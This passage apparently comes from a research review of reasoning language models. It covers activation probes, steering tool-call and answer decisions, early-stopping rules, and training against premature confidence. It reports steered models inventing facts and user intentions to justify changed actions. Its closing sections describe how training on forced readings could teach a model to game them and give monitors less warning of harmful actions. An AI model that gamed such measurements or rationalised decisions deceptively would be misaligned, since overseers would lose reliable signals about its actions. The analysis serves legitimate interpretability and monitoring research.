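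Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations. Adding a direction associated with the target action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Another intervention replaced part or all of the state at these tokens with the corresponding state from a donor prefix, where the model preferred another move.

| Edit | Any change of action | Change to the intended action |
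|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the target | Not given | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction | Not given | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the state | Not given | 0% |
| Replacing the whole 12-token state | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Skipping one component of a layer | Up to 29.2% | No target |

When the researchers replaced the whole state, about five in six of the resulting changes were to the donor's move. If the replacement had only disrupted the model, causing random changes among the three other moves, about one in three would have been. The state therefore seems to contain some information about which move to make. However, the figures come from the best layer the researchers tested, and they would be consistent with a sample of only 24 pairs, six of which changed. The steering rates would be consistent with one success in 28 cases for each direction, which would not rule out a moderate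 effect.

The decoding and steering results also aren't directly comparable, because the classifier predicted decisiveness, which doesn't depend on which move is ahead, while the edits were meant to change the choice of move. Testing whether the decoded information controls anything would require raising or lowering decisiveness and measuring the result. Another option would be to check whether the preferred move can be decoded from these 12 tokens before trying to change it.

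Even a successful edit at this site would leave most of the model's information intact. While processing the suffix, the model can still attend to the grid and to hundreds or thousands of earlier reasoning tokens. An edit at one layer also can't change the information that later tokens get from lower layers. An inserted sentence has a broader effect because the model processes it through every layer. The weak results therefore don't show that the model ignores its internal state at these tokens, and Okcu and colleagues don't claim that they do.

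### Choices decoded before reasoning begins

Other researchers have had more success with activation edits. They first showed that a probe could predict the model's eventual choice before it wrote any reasoning, then edited activations using directions calculated at that point.

Cox and colleagues did this with five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which had no special training in long reasoning. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. For each answer, they averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning, and they used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They also tested how often the answer changed when they removed the reasoning or altered it in the way described earlier.

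| Task | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, reasoning altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The ranges cover the five models. The two text edits used 50 initially correct answers per model and task. In the anachronism task, the models had to say whether a sentence contained something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. The probes predicted their answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the answers rarely depended on having any reasoning. Misleading reasoning still overturned more than half of them in every model.

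A probe may also detect a property of the prompt that leads to the choice, rather than a choice the model has already made. This is a particular concern in one of the two tool-use benchmarks that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, which combines requests that none of the available tools can fulfil with requests that a tool plainly fits. A probe that distinguishes the two kinds of request will usually predict whether the model calls a tool. Cox and colleagues accept that their own probes may similarly detect concepts, such as plausibility, that imply an answer in context.

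Esakkiraja and colleagues also tracked the probes' accuracy during the reasoning. It dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through and recovered towards the end. In the two main models, the probes' predictions before reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time. They matched less often in gpt-oss-20b, so its early tendencies may be less durable.

### Steering tool calls

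To test whether the early signal could control the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the average activations before reasoning for cases with and without a tool call. The difference between these averages gave the steering direction $v$. They then changed the activations $h$ at one layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should encourage a call and a negative $\alpha$ should prevent it. The researchers tested 100 cases in each direction, applying the edit while the model processed the prompt and throughout generation. The table shows how often the strongest edit changed the decision.

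| Model and benchmark | Call prevented, with reasoning | Call prevented, without | Call induced, with reasoning | Call induced, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | Not tested | 21% | Not tested |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | Not tested | 79% | Not tested |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7–79%, but the lowest rate with reasoning at the strongest setting is 11%. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so disturbing the model doesn't alone explain the effect.

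The written reasoning often supported the new decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool adjusted the volume. The unedited model explained that it couldn't play the song. Under steering, it decided that the right response was to set the volume to 100. Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed, and agreed on 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. They classified 53 of these as inventing facts, parameter values or user intentions.

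Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises a decision encoded beforehand, but when the model is steered, the reasoning may help to produce the new decision. Steering Qwen3-4B was more effective with reasoning than without it in all four comparisons. If the reasoning only justified a fixed decision, adding it shouldn't make the decision easier to change. Steering may make each sentence of the reasoning slightly more favourable to a tool call, and the model then continues from those sentences.

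The edits were also very large. Adding $v$ once would move the average no-call activation to the average call activation at the position where the researchers calculated $v$. They added $4v$, $8v$ or $12v$, or up to $30v$ for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were larger. Adding $4v$ changed only 3–16% of decisions made with reasoning. The results show that a strong push along $v$ can change a decision, but not that ordinary differences along $v$ determine it.

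In every combination of model, benchmark and steering direction, the cases where the decision changed had longer reasoning before the edit, on average, than the cases where it did not. Longer reasoning may indicate that the original decision was close. This would fit the maze results, where an inserted sentence succeeded most often when the eventual action had a low probability.

### Steering two-option answers

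Cox and colleagues used nearly the same method on their questions, adding the direction at every token the model generated. In all twenty combinations of model and task, steering towards the opposite answer changed more answers than adding a random direction of equal size. But the random direction also changed many answers, often approaching 50%. A model that can no longer reason and guesses between two options will change its answer about half the time.

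GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning in cases where steering produced a wrong answer. In a random sample of 200 cases, 47 contained false statements that supported the new answer. For example, one model changed its judgement of a sports sentence after writing that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. Another 40 contained only true statements, but the answer didn't follow from them. In 108 cases, more than half the sample, the reasoning was incoherent, with some false statements and an answer that didn't follow.

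The 40 cases with true statements are not conclusive evidence that steering changed the answer without going through the written reasoning, because Cox and colleagues also applied the edit while the model wrote its answer. The edit could therefore have pushed the model directly towards a particular word. They acknowledge this possibility and suggest stopping the edit before the final answer.

### Why steering failed in the maze

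The three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Difference | Okcu and colleagues | Esakkiraja and colleagues | Cox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Four moves | Call a tool or not | Two answers |
| Source of the steering direction | During reasoning | Before reasoning | Before reasoning |
| Where the edit applies | Up to 12 tokens before the suffix | Prompt and all generated tokens | All generated tokens |
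| Reasoning text | Fixed | Written under steering | Written under steering |
| Main models | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 |

Whether steering can change the reasoning text seems especially important. In the maze, the steered model had to choose after reading its original reasoning, which usually supported the original move. In the other two studies, steering could also change the reasoning, and the maze experiments show that text can strongly influence a choice. The number of options also matters, because any switch between two options reaches the target, while a switch among four moves may land on a move other than the target.

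These differences can't be the whole explanation, because Cox and colleagues also tried their method on gpt-oss-20b. The choice had two options, the direction came from before the reasoning, and the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The effect was still negligible compared with a random direction, even on the anachronism task, where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9. The model itself may therefore be hard to steer with these methods.

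Cox and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning makes the final answer depend more on the written text and less on the early signal. That would fit the strong effects of text in the maze. But Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B are also reasoning models, and steering changed many of their tool decisions. No edit in these studies reliably steered gpt-oss-20b, and its mixture-of-experts design may be another reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought it would need a different technique. It is therefore unclear whether the early signal has little influence on gpt-oss-20b's choices or the edits were unsuitable.

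It is also unclear whether the state before reasoning controls the choice in the models that responded to the edit, because in both successful studies the edit continued during the reasoning. Researchers could test this by applying the edit only at the end of the prompt and then letting the model reason normally. They could also give reasoning written under steering to an unedited model and take a forced reading. If the unedited model made the same new choice, the text alone could explain the change.

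## Uses in stopping, checking and training

If a model's choice settles long before its reasoning ends, a system could stop the model early and save the remaining tokens. Readings taken during the reasoning could also help judge whether the final answer is right, or serve as a signal for training the model. Researchers have tested these uses on question answering, and the results may not carry over to actions.

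### How a stopping rule works

A stopping rule runs while the model is reasoning:

1. Let the model write the next piece of reasoning, such as a sentence.
2. Compute a signal from the prefix, such as the model's confidence in a trial answer.
3. If the signal is below a set threshold, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and have the model answer.

Tan and colleagues describe several published rules in this form, which differ mainly in the signal they use. In one, the model gives a trial answer every 32 to 128 tokens and stops reasoning when several in a row agree. Others require the trial answer to have high token probabilities or low entropy, or use an activation probe that predicts whether the current answer is correct.

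These signals only suggest that the choice has settled, since no rule can locate the commitment point until the trace is complete.

A system could also decide whether to reason at all, but Tan and colleagues found this harder. When a 7-billion-parameter model skipped reasoning on every problem in MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 78.0%. When it skipped reasoning only if its self-rated confidence was high, it skipped 76.8% of the problems and its accuracy fell by 10.4 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model using the same method skipped only 8.0%. Deciding from the token probabilities of a trial answer was safer for the larger model but saved only 4.6% of the tokens.

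### Predicting the commitment point

Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a model has reached its final answer. They used forced readings to label each sentence as having no confident guess, an intermediate guess or the final answer. Labelling requires the complete trace, but the trained probe needs only activations from the current sentence and a few before it. The system stops when the probe predicts "final answer" for a set number of consecutive sentences.

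On MATH-500, full reasoning was correct 80% of the time. Stopping at the first such prediction kept 89% of that accuracy (about 71% correct) and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% (about 78% correct) and saved 26% of the tokens.

The same probe, trained only on MATH-500, saved 25% of tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA Diamond. It was much less useful on the logic puzzles, where it saved 6% and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

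Some of the losses come from stopping too soon. When the rule required two predictions in a row, the probe for gpt-oss-20b signalled too early, before the largest jump in confidence, in 6% of MATH-500 traces and up to 20% of traces on the other tasks. For gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500, the median saving was 55%, but the probe signalled too early in 16% of traces and missed the final answer in 25%.

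Even a perfect probe of this kind would stop on wrong answers, because its labels show whether an answer matches the model's eventual answer. It would save tokens but would not correct the model's mistakes.

### Savings on easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* uses its answer probe to stop the reasoning, then takes the probe's own prediction as the answer. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy. The detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 describe other settings:

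| Questions | Probe confidence needed to stop | Tokens saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 95% | 68% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80% | 50% | 97% |

The figures in the abstract probably come from a looser threshold for MMLU-Redux and a stricter one for GPQA Diamond. The probe's confidence was well calibrated on both sets, so a threshold on it is meaningful. But the two settings in the table use different thresholds, and anyone deploying the system would have to choose one before knowing how hard the questions would be.

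The savings on MMLU-Redux should also be compared with answering without any reasoning. Since the probe was often right from the start, answering immediately might keep much of the accuracy and save every reasoning token. The benefit of a stopping rule is its improvement over that baseline, especially on a mixture of easy and hard questions.

### When trial answers are misleading

A trial answer can look settled before the model has finished reasoning. Min and colleagues compared three stopping rules based on trial answers with their own rule, which also checks whether the reasoning has started to repeat itself. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of maths and science questions, with the share of tokens saved in brackets.

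| Stopping rule | R1-Distill-7B | Nemotron-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Trial answers agree | 35.1% (82%) | 21.9% (84%) | 23.2% (91%) |
| Trial answers agree and seem certain | 45.9% (37%) | 58.3% (−5%) | 79.7% (3%) |
| One confident trial answer | 57.9% (22%) | 61.2% (−31%) | 81.3% (22%) |
| Repetition, then confident and stable answers | 60.2% (36%) | 64.7% (20%) | 82.5% (28%) |

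Stopping as soon as trial answers agree ends the reasoning far too early. Requiring a confident answer mostly preserves accuracy, but the trial answers can use more tokens than stopping early saves. On GPQA Diamond, Nemotron-8B generated about four times as many tokens under the confidence rule as with full reasoning.

Min and colleagues use a small model to compare each reasoning step with the previous one, and ask for a trial answer only when the two are similar. They stop the reasoning if the answer has a confidence above 0.98 and the next repetitive step gives the same answer with nearly the same confidence. Without the repetition check, accuracy on R1-Distill-7B fell by 4.1 points, which supports their claim that trial answers alone are not enough.

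A second part of the rule stops long, repetitive traces even if the answer never passes the stricter test. Without it, the saving on R1-Distill-7B falls from 36% to 23%. In the three models examined, 53–68% of the traces stopped this way ended in a wrong answer both with and without the rule. Much of this saving therefore comes from stopping early on problems that the model wasn't going to solve.

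The small gains in accuracy are less certain. The averages give each question set equal weight, although two of the five are AIME sets of only 30 problems each. For R1-Distill-7B, the entire gain of 2.2 points comes from about four more correct answers on these two sets. Accuracy was the same or slightly lower on the other three.

### Checking whether an answer is right

*STEP* uses forced readings to estimate whether a multiple-choice answer is correct. The model writes its reasoning one statement per line, and the researchers take a reading after each line. They then average the probability of the model's final answer over all the readings, with more weight on later ones:

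$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\, q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{\beta i/T}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of the final answer after line $i$, $T$ is the number of lines, and $\beta$ controls how much the later readings count. With $\beta = 0$, the score is a plain average. The method needs no training and generates no extra text.

The table compares its AUROC with those of two alternatives. The first is the best of three statistics computed from the token probabilities of the model's whole output. The second is the share of readings in which the final answer leads, regardless of the size of the lead.

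| Model and questions | Output statistics | Share of readings led | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Belebele | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC (Challenge) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, Belebele | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
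| Llama-3-8B, ARC (Challenge) | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and Belebele tests reading comprehension. Keeping the full probabilities helps in every row, although the advantage is less consistent for catching the rare wrong answers. On Belebele, the weighted average had a slightly lower area under the precision–recall curve for errors than the share of readings led (0.47 against 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B).

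The comparison omits an obvious alternative, the probability of the answer in the last reading alone. The output statistics don't test this, because they combine every token the model wrote, including the reasoning. In Llama-3-8B, AUROC rose with $\beta$ until $\beta$ reached about 5 to 10, then stayed stable. With six lines and $\beta = 10$, the last reading has 81% of the weight. A single reading at the end might therefore work nearly as well as the whole series, in which case most of the improvement would come from asking for the answer directly.

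The emphasis on later readings may not suit long traces, where Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues found early confidence more informative. The traces in *STEP* usually have fewer than ten lines and come from two models that weren't specially trained to reason. The method also uses logits, so it suits the four moves in the maze better than it suits most tool calls.

### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

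*STEP* treats confidence along the trace as evidence that the answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, published in May 2026, treats early confidence as a warning that the reasoning is flawed. These views are compatible because a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

The researchers cut traces from two 32-billion-parameter models at 10% intervals from 0% to 100%. At each cut, they sampled several forced answers and counted how many matched the model's final answer. They calculated the rank correlation between this count and the position of the cut. A correlation of at least 0.4 counted as gradual confidence, and a lower one as premature confidence. Another model, o3-mini, checked each statement in the trace against the question and the earlier statements.

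| Questions | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, gradual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning test) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The difference is large only on CommonsenseQA (CSQA). On MuSR, the order reverses at some other thresholds. The CSQA pattern holds among correct answers, where 10.0% of premature traces and 4.8% of gradual ones contained a flaw. It also holds with DeepSeek-R1 as the checker, which found flaws in 30.0% of all premature traces and 20.4% of gradual ones, a smaller gap than o3-mini found (40.0% and 16.2%).

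The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. In one case, the question was what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder doesn't prevent someone from going to jail and is likely to cause it, but then chose "go to jail".

When a model's reasoning contradicts its final answer, the correlation can be low even if the model wasn't confident early. For example, if the reasoning leads towards option D but the model finally answers A, forced answers may agree with A less and less as the trace goes on. The measure would then classify the trace as premature because of the contradiction.

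Rank correlation also ignores how high the agreement is. A trace that rises steadily from 90% to 100% has a correlation of 1 and counts as gradual, although the model was confident from the start. A trace that stays at 20% until the last cut and then jumps to 100% has a correlation of 0.5. It counts as gradual at the default threshold but as premature at the stricter thresholds the researchers also tried. The groups therefore differ in how steadily agreement rises, which is not quite the same as how early the model becomes confident.

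### Training a model to settle gradually

The same researchers then used forced answers to train models. They started from a standard method in which a model writes eight attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. To each attempt's score they added a penalty based on six cuts:

$$P = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

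Here $c_k$ is how often the forced answer at cut $k$ is correct (or, in some experiments, the probability of the correct answer), and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A negative penalty is a bonus. Four invented attempts show what the formula rewards:

| Attempt | Share correct at the six cuts | Penalty (with $\eta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Gradually becomes right | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | −0.78 |
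| Firmly wrong throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Firmly wrong, then right | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 |

The reward depends on knowing the correct answer to every training question. Ordinary training on these tasks already uses those answers to score the final result, so the paper's claim that the method needs "no external labels" is accurate only in the sense that it needs no additional ones. In particular, nobody has to grade individual reasoning steps.

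Using correct answers also means that the reward measures accuracy, whereas the first part of the study measured agreement with the model's own final answer. A model that is certain of a wrong answer for half the trace and then switches to the right one gets the largest bonus in the table. The training therefore rewards accuracy that grows during the reasoning, whether or not confidence also grows.

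### Results of the training

The largest improvement was on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

| Task and model size | Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hard (3B) | Accuracy | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Countdown, easy (3B) | Accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Science questions (8B) | Accuracy | 71.7% | 77.5% |
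| Hard maths problems (7B) | Accuracy | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2025 (1.5B) | Solved within 64 attempts | 36.7% | 43.3% |

On hard Countdown, the share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5% overall, and from 23.5% to 9.2% among traces with correct answers. This drop is better evidence of improved reasoning than accuracy alone, because the penalty didn't use the flaw checker.

Part of the gain came from rewarding wrong attempts that passed through the right answer. When the researchers applied the penalty only to attempts that ended correctly, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. The ordinary training may also have gone badly. Allowing the resulting model 128 attempts raised its success rate only from 19.1% to 24.0%, so it seems to have repeated much the same answers. The paper's appendix gives a baseline of about 30% for this setting, which would make the full gain closer to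 31 points.

The AIME result is two more problems solved out of 30. The gain on HMMT, another competition with 30 problems, was also two. The researchers had used HMMT to choose which version of the trained model to test.

They also report that the average of the weighted sum, which they call the premature confidence score, fell from −0.018 to −0.298 on hard Countdown. They trained the model to reduce this score, so the fall mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. The score would also fall if only the final answers improved. A rise of 42 percentage points in accuracy at the last cut would lower it by 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, three-quarters of the change, even if every earlier reading stayed the same.

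### Should a model always settle gradually?

Choosing an answer immediately is reasonable when a model can already answer correctly without further reasoning. Even on CSQA, where early choices were most strongly linked to flaws, o3-mini found no flaw in 60% of the premature traces. Flagging every early choice would therefore produce more false alarms than correct flags.

The paper also finds that larger models are more prone to premature confidence before this training. This may be because they know more of the answers. Comparing several traces of the same question from the same model would separate the effect of early confidence from that of the question's difficulty.

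The training could also teach a model to write reasoning it doesn't need, because an attempt that is right from the start earns no bonus. Min and colleagues did nearly the opposite when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding shorter correct traces. Its average accuracy on three question sets rose from 63.0% to 67.0%, and it used 35% fewer tokens. A developer who wants both short traces and confidence that builds gradually would have to balance conflicting rewards.

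### Training on the measurement

A measurement can become less informative once a model is trained to score well on it. A model could earn a bonus by writing an opening that makes its forced answers wrong, then reaching the right answer as before. It has little opportunity to manipulate the reading at the empty prefix, which is essentially the same for every attempt at a question. The readings at 20% and 40% depend on what the model has written, so training can favour text that lowers them.

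The lower rate of flaws suggests this isn't all that happened. The researchers also inserted misleading hints into maths problems and searched the reasoning for words that acknowledged them. The trained 7-billion-parameter model mentioned the hint in 22.2% of AIME cases, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training. On a second set of problems, the rate rose from 5.4% to 8.2%. The model improved on a test that wasn't part of the reward, but it still didn't mention the hint in most cases.

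A more direct check would use a measurement not used in training, such as an activation probe or a different answer-forcing suffix. If a probe could still predict the answer early in the reasoning, even though the forced readings now shifted gradually, the training would have changed the readings more than the process that produces them.

### Irreversible actions

Unlike a wrong answer to an exam question, a mistaken file deletion or payment may be impossible for the agent to correct, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether early stopping is safe. Scalena and colleagues warn that even a small share of premature stops may be unacceptable in medical, legal or safety-critical uses.

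Small error rates also add up over a sequence of actions. If a rule stopped too early in 6% of decisions, as the probe for gpt-oss-20b did on MATH-500, a run of 13 independent decisions would contain at least one premature stop 55% of the time. A premature stop doesn't always change the action, so researchers would need to measure how often it does and how harmful the changed actions are.

Let $\Delta$ be the extra probability of a harmful action caused by stopping, $H$ the cost of that harm, and $C$ the cost of the reasoning that stopping avoids. Stopping is worthwhile only if

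$$\Delta \times H < C$$

When $H$ is very large, $\Delta$ has to be tiny, and showing this takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a rule causes harm in fewer than one in 1,000 decisions, researchers would need about 3,000 independent test decisions with no harmful results. The tests would also have to include the tools and situations the agent will encounter in use, because the probes' error rates varied widely even between sets of questions.

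A correctness score would need similar evidence. It would have to add up the probabilities of equally good actions and detect the rare harmful ones, even when the model is confident. The classifier that predicts deteriorating moves in the maze is a step towards this, although most of its warnings would be false. For an irreversible action, a false alarm may lead only to some extra reasoning or a request for human approval, so a system could start using such warnings to delay actions long before it could safely skip the remaining reasoning when confidence is high.

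Another risk of training an agent to settle gradually is that it may learn to keep its early forced readings undecided. A monitor that relied on those readings would then get less warning of a harmful action. Before using this training, developers would need to show that forced readings predict the agent's actions as early and as accurately after training as before.
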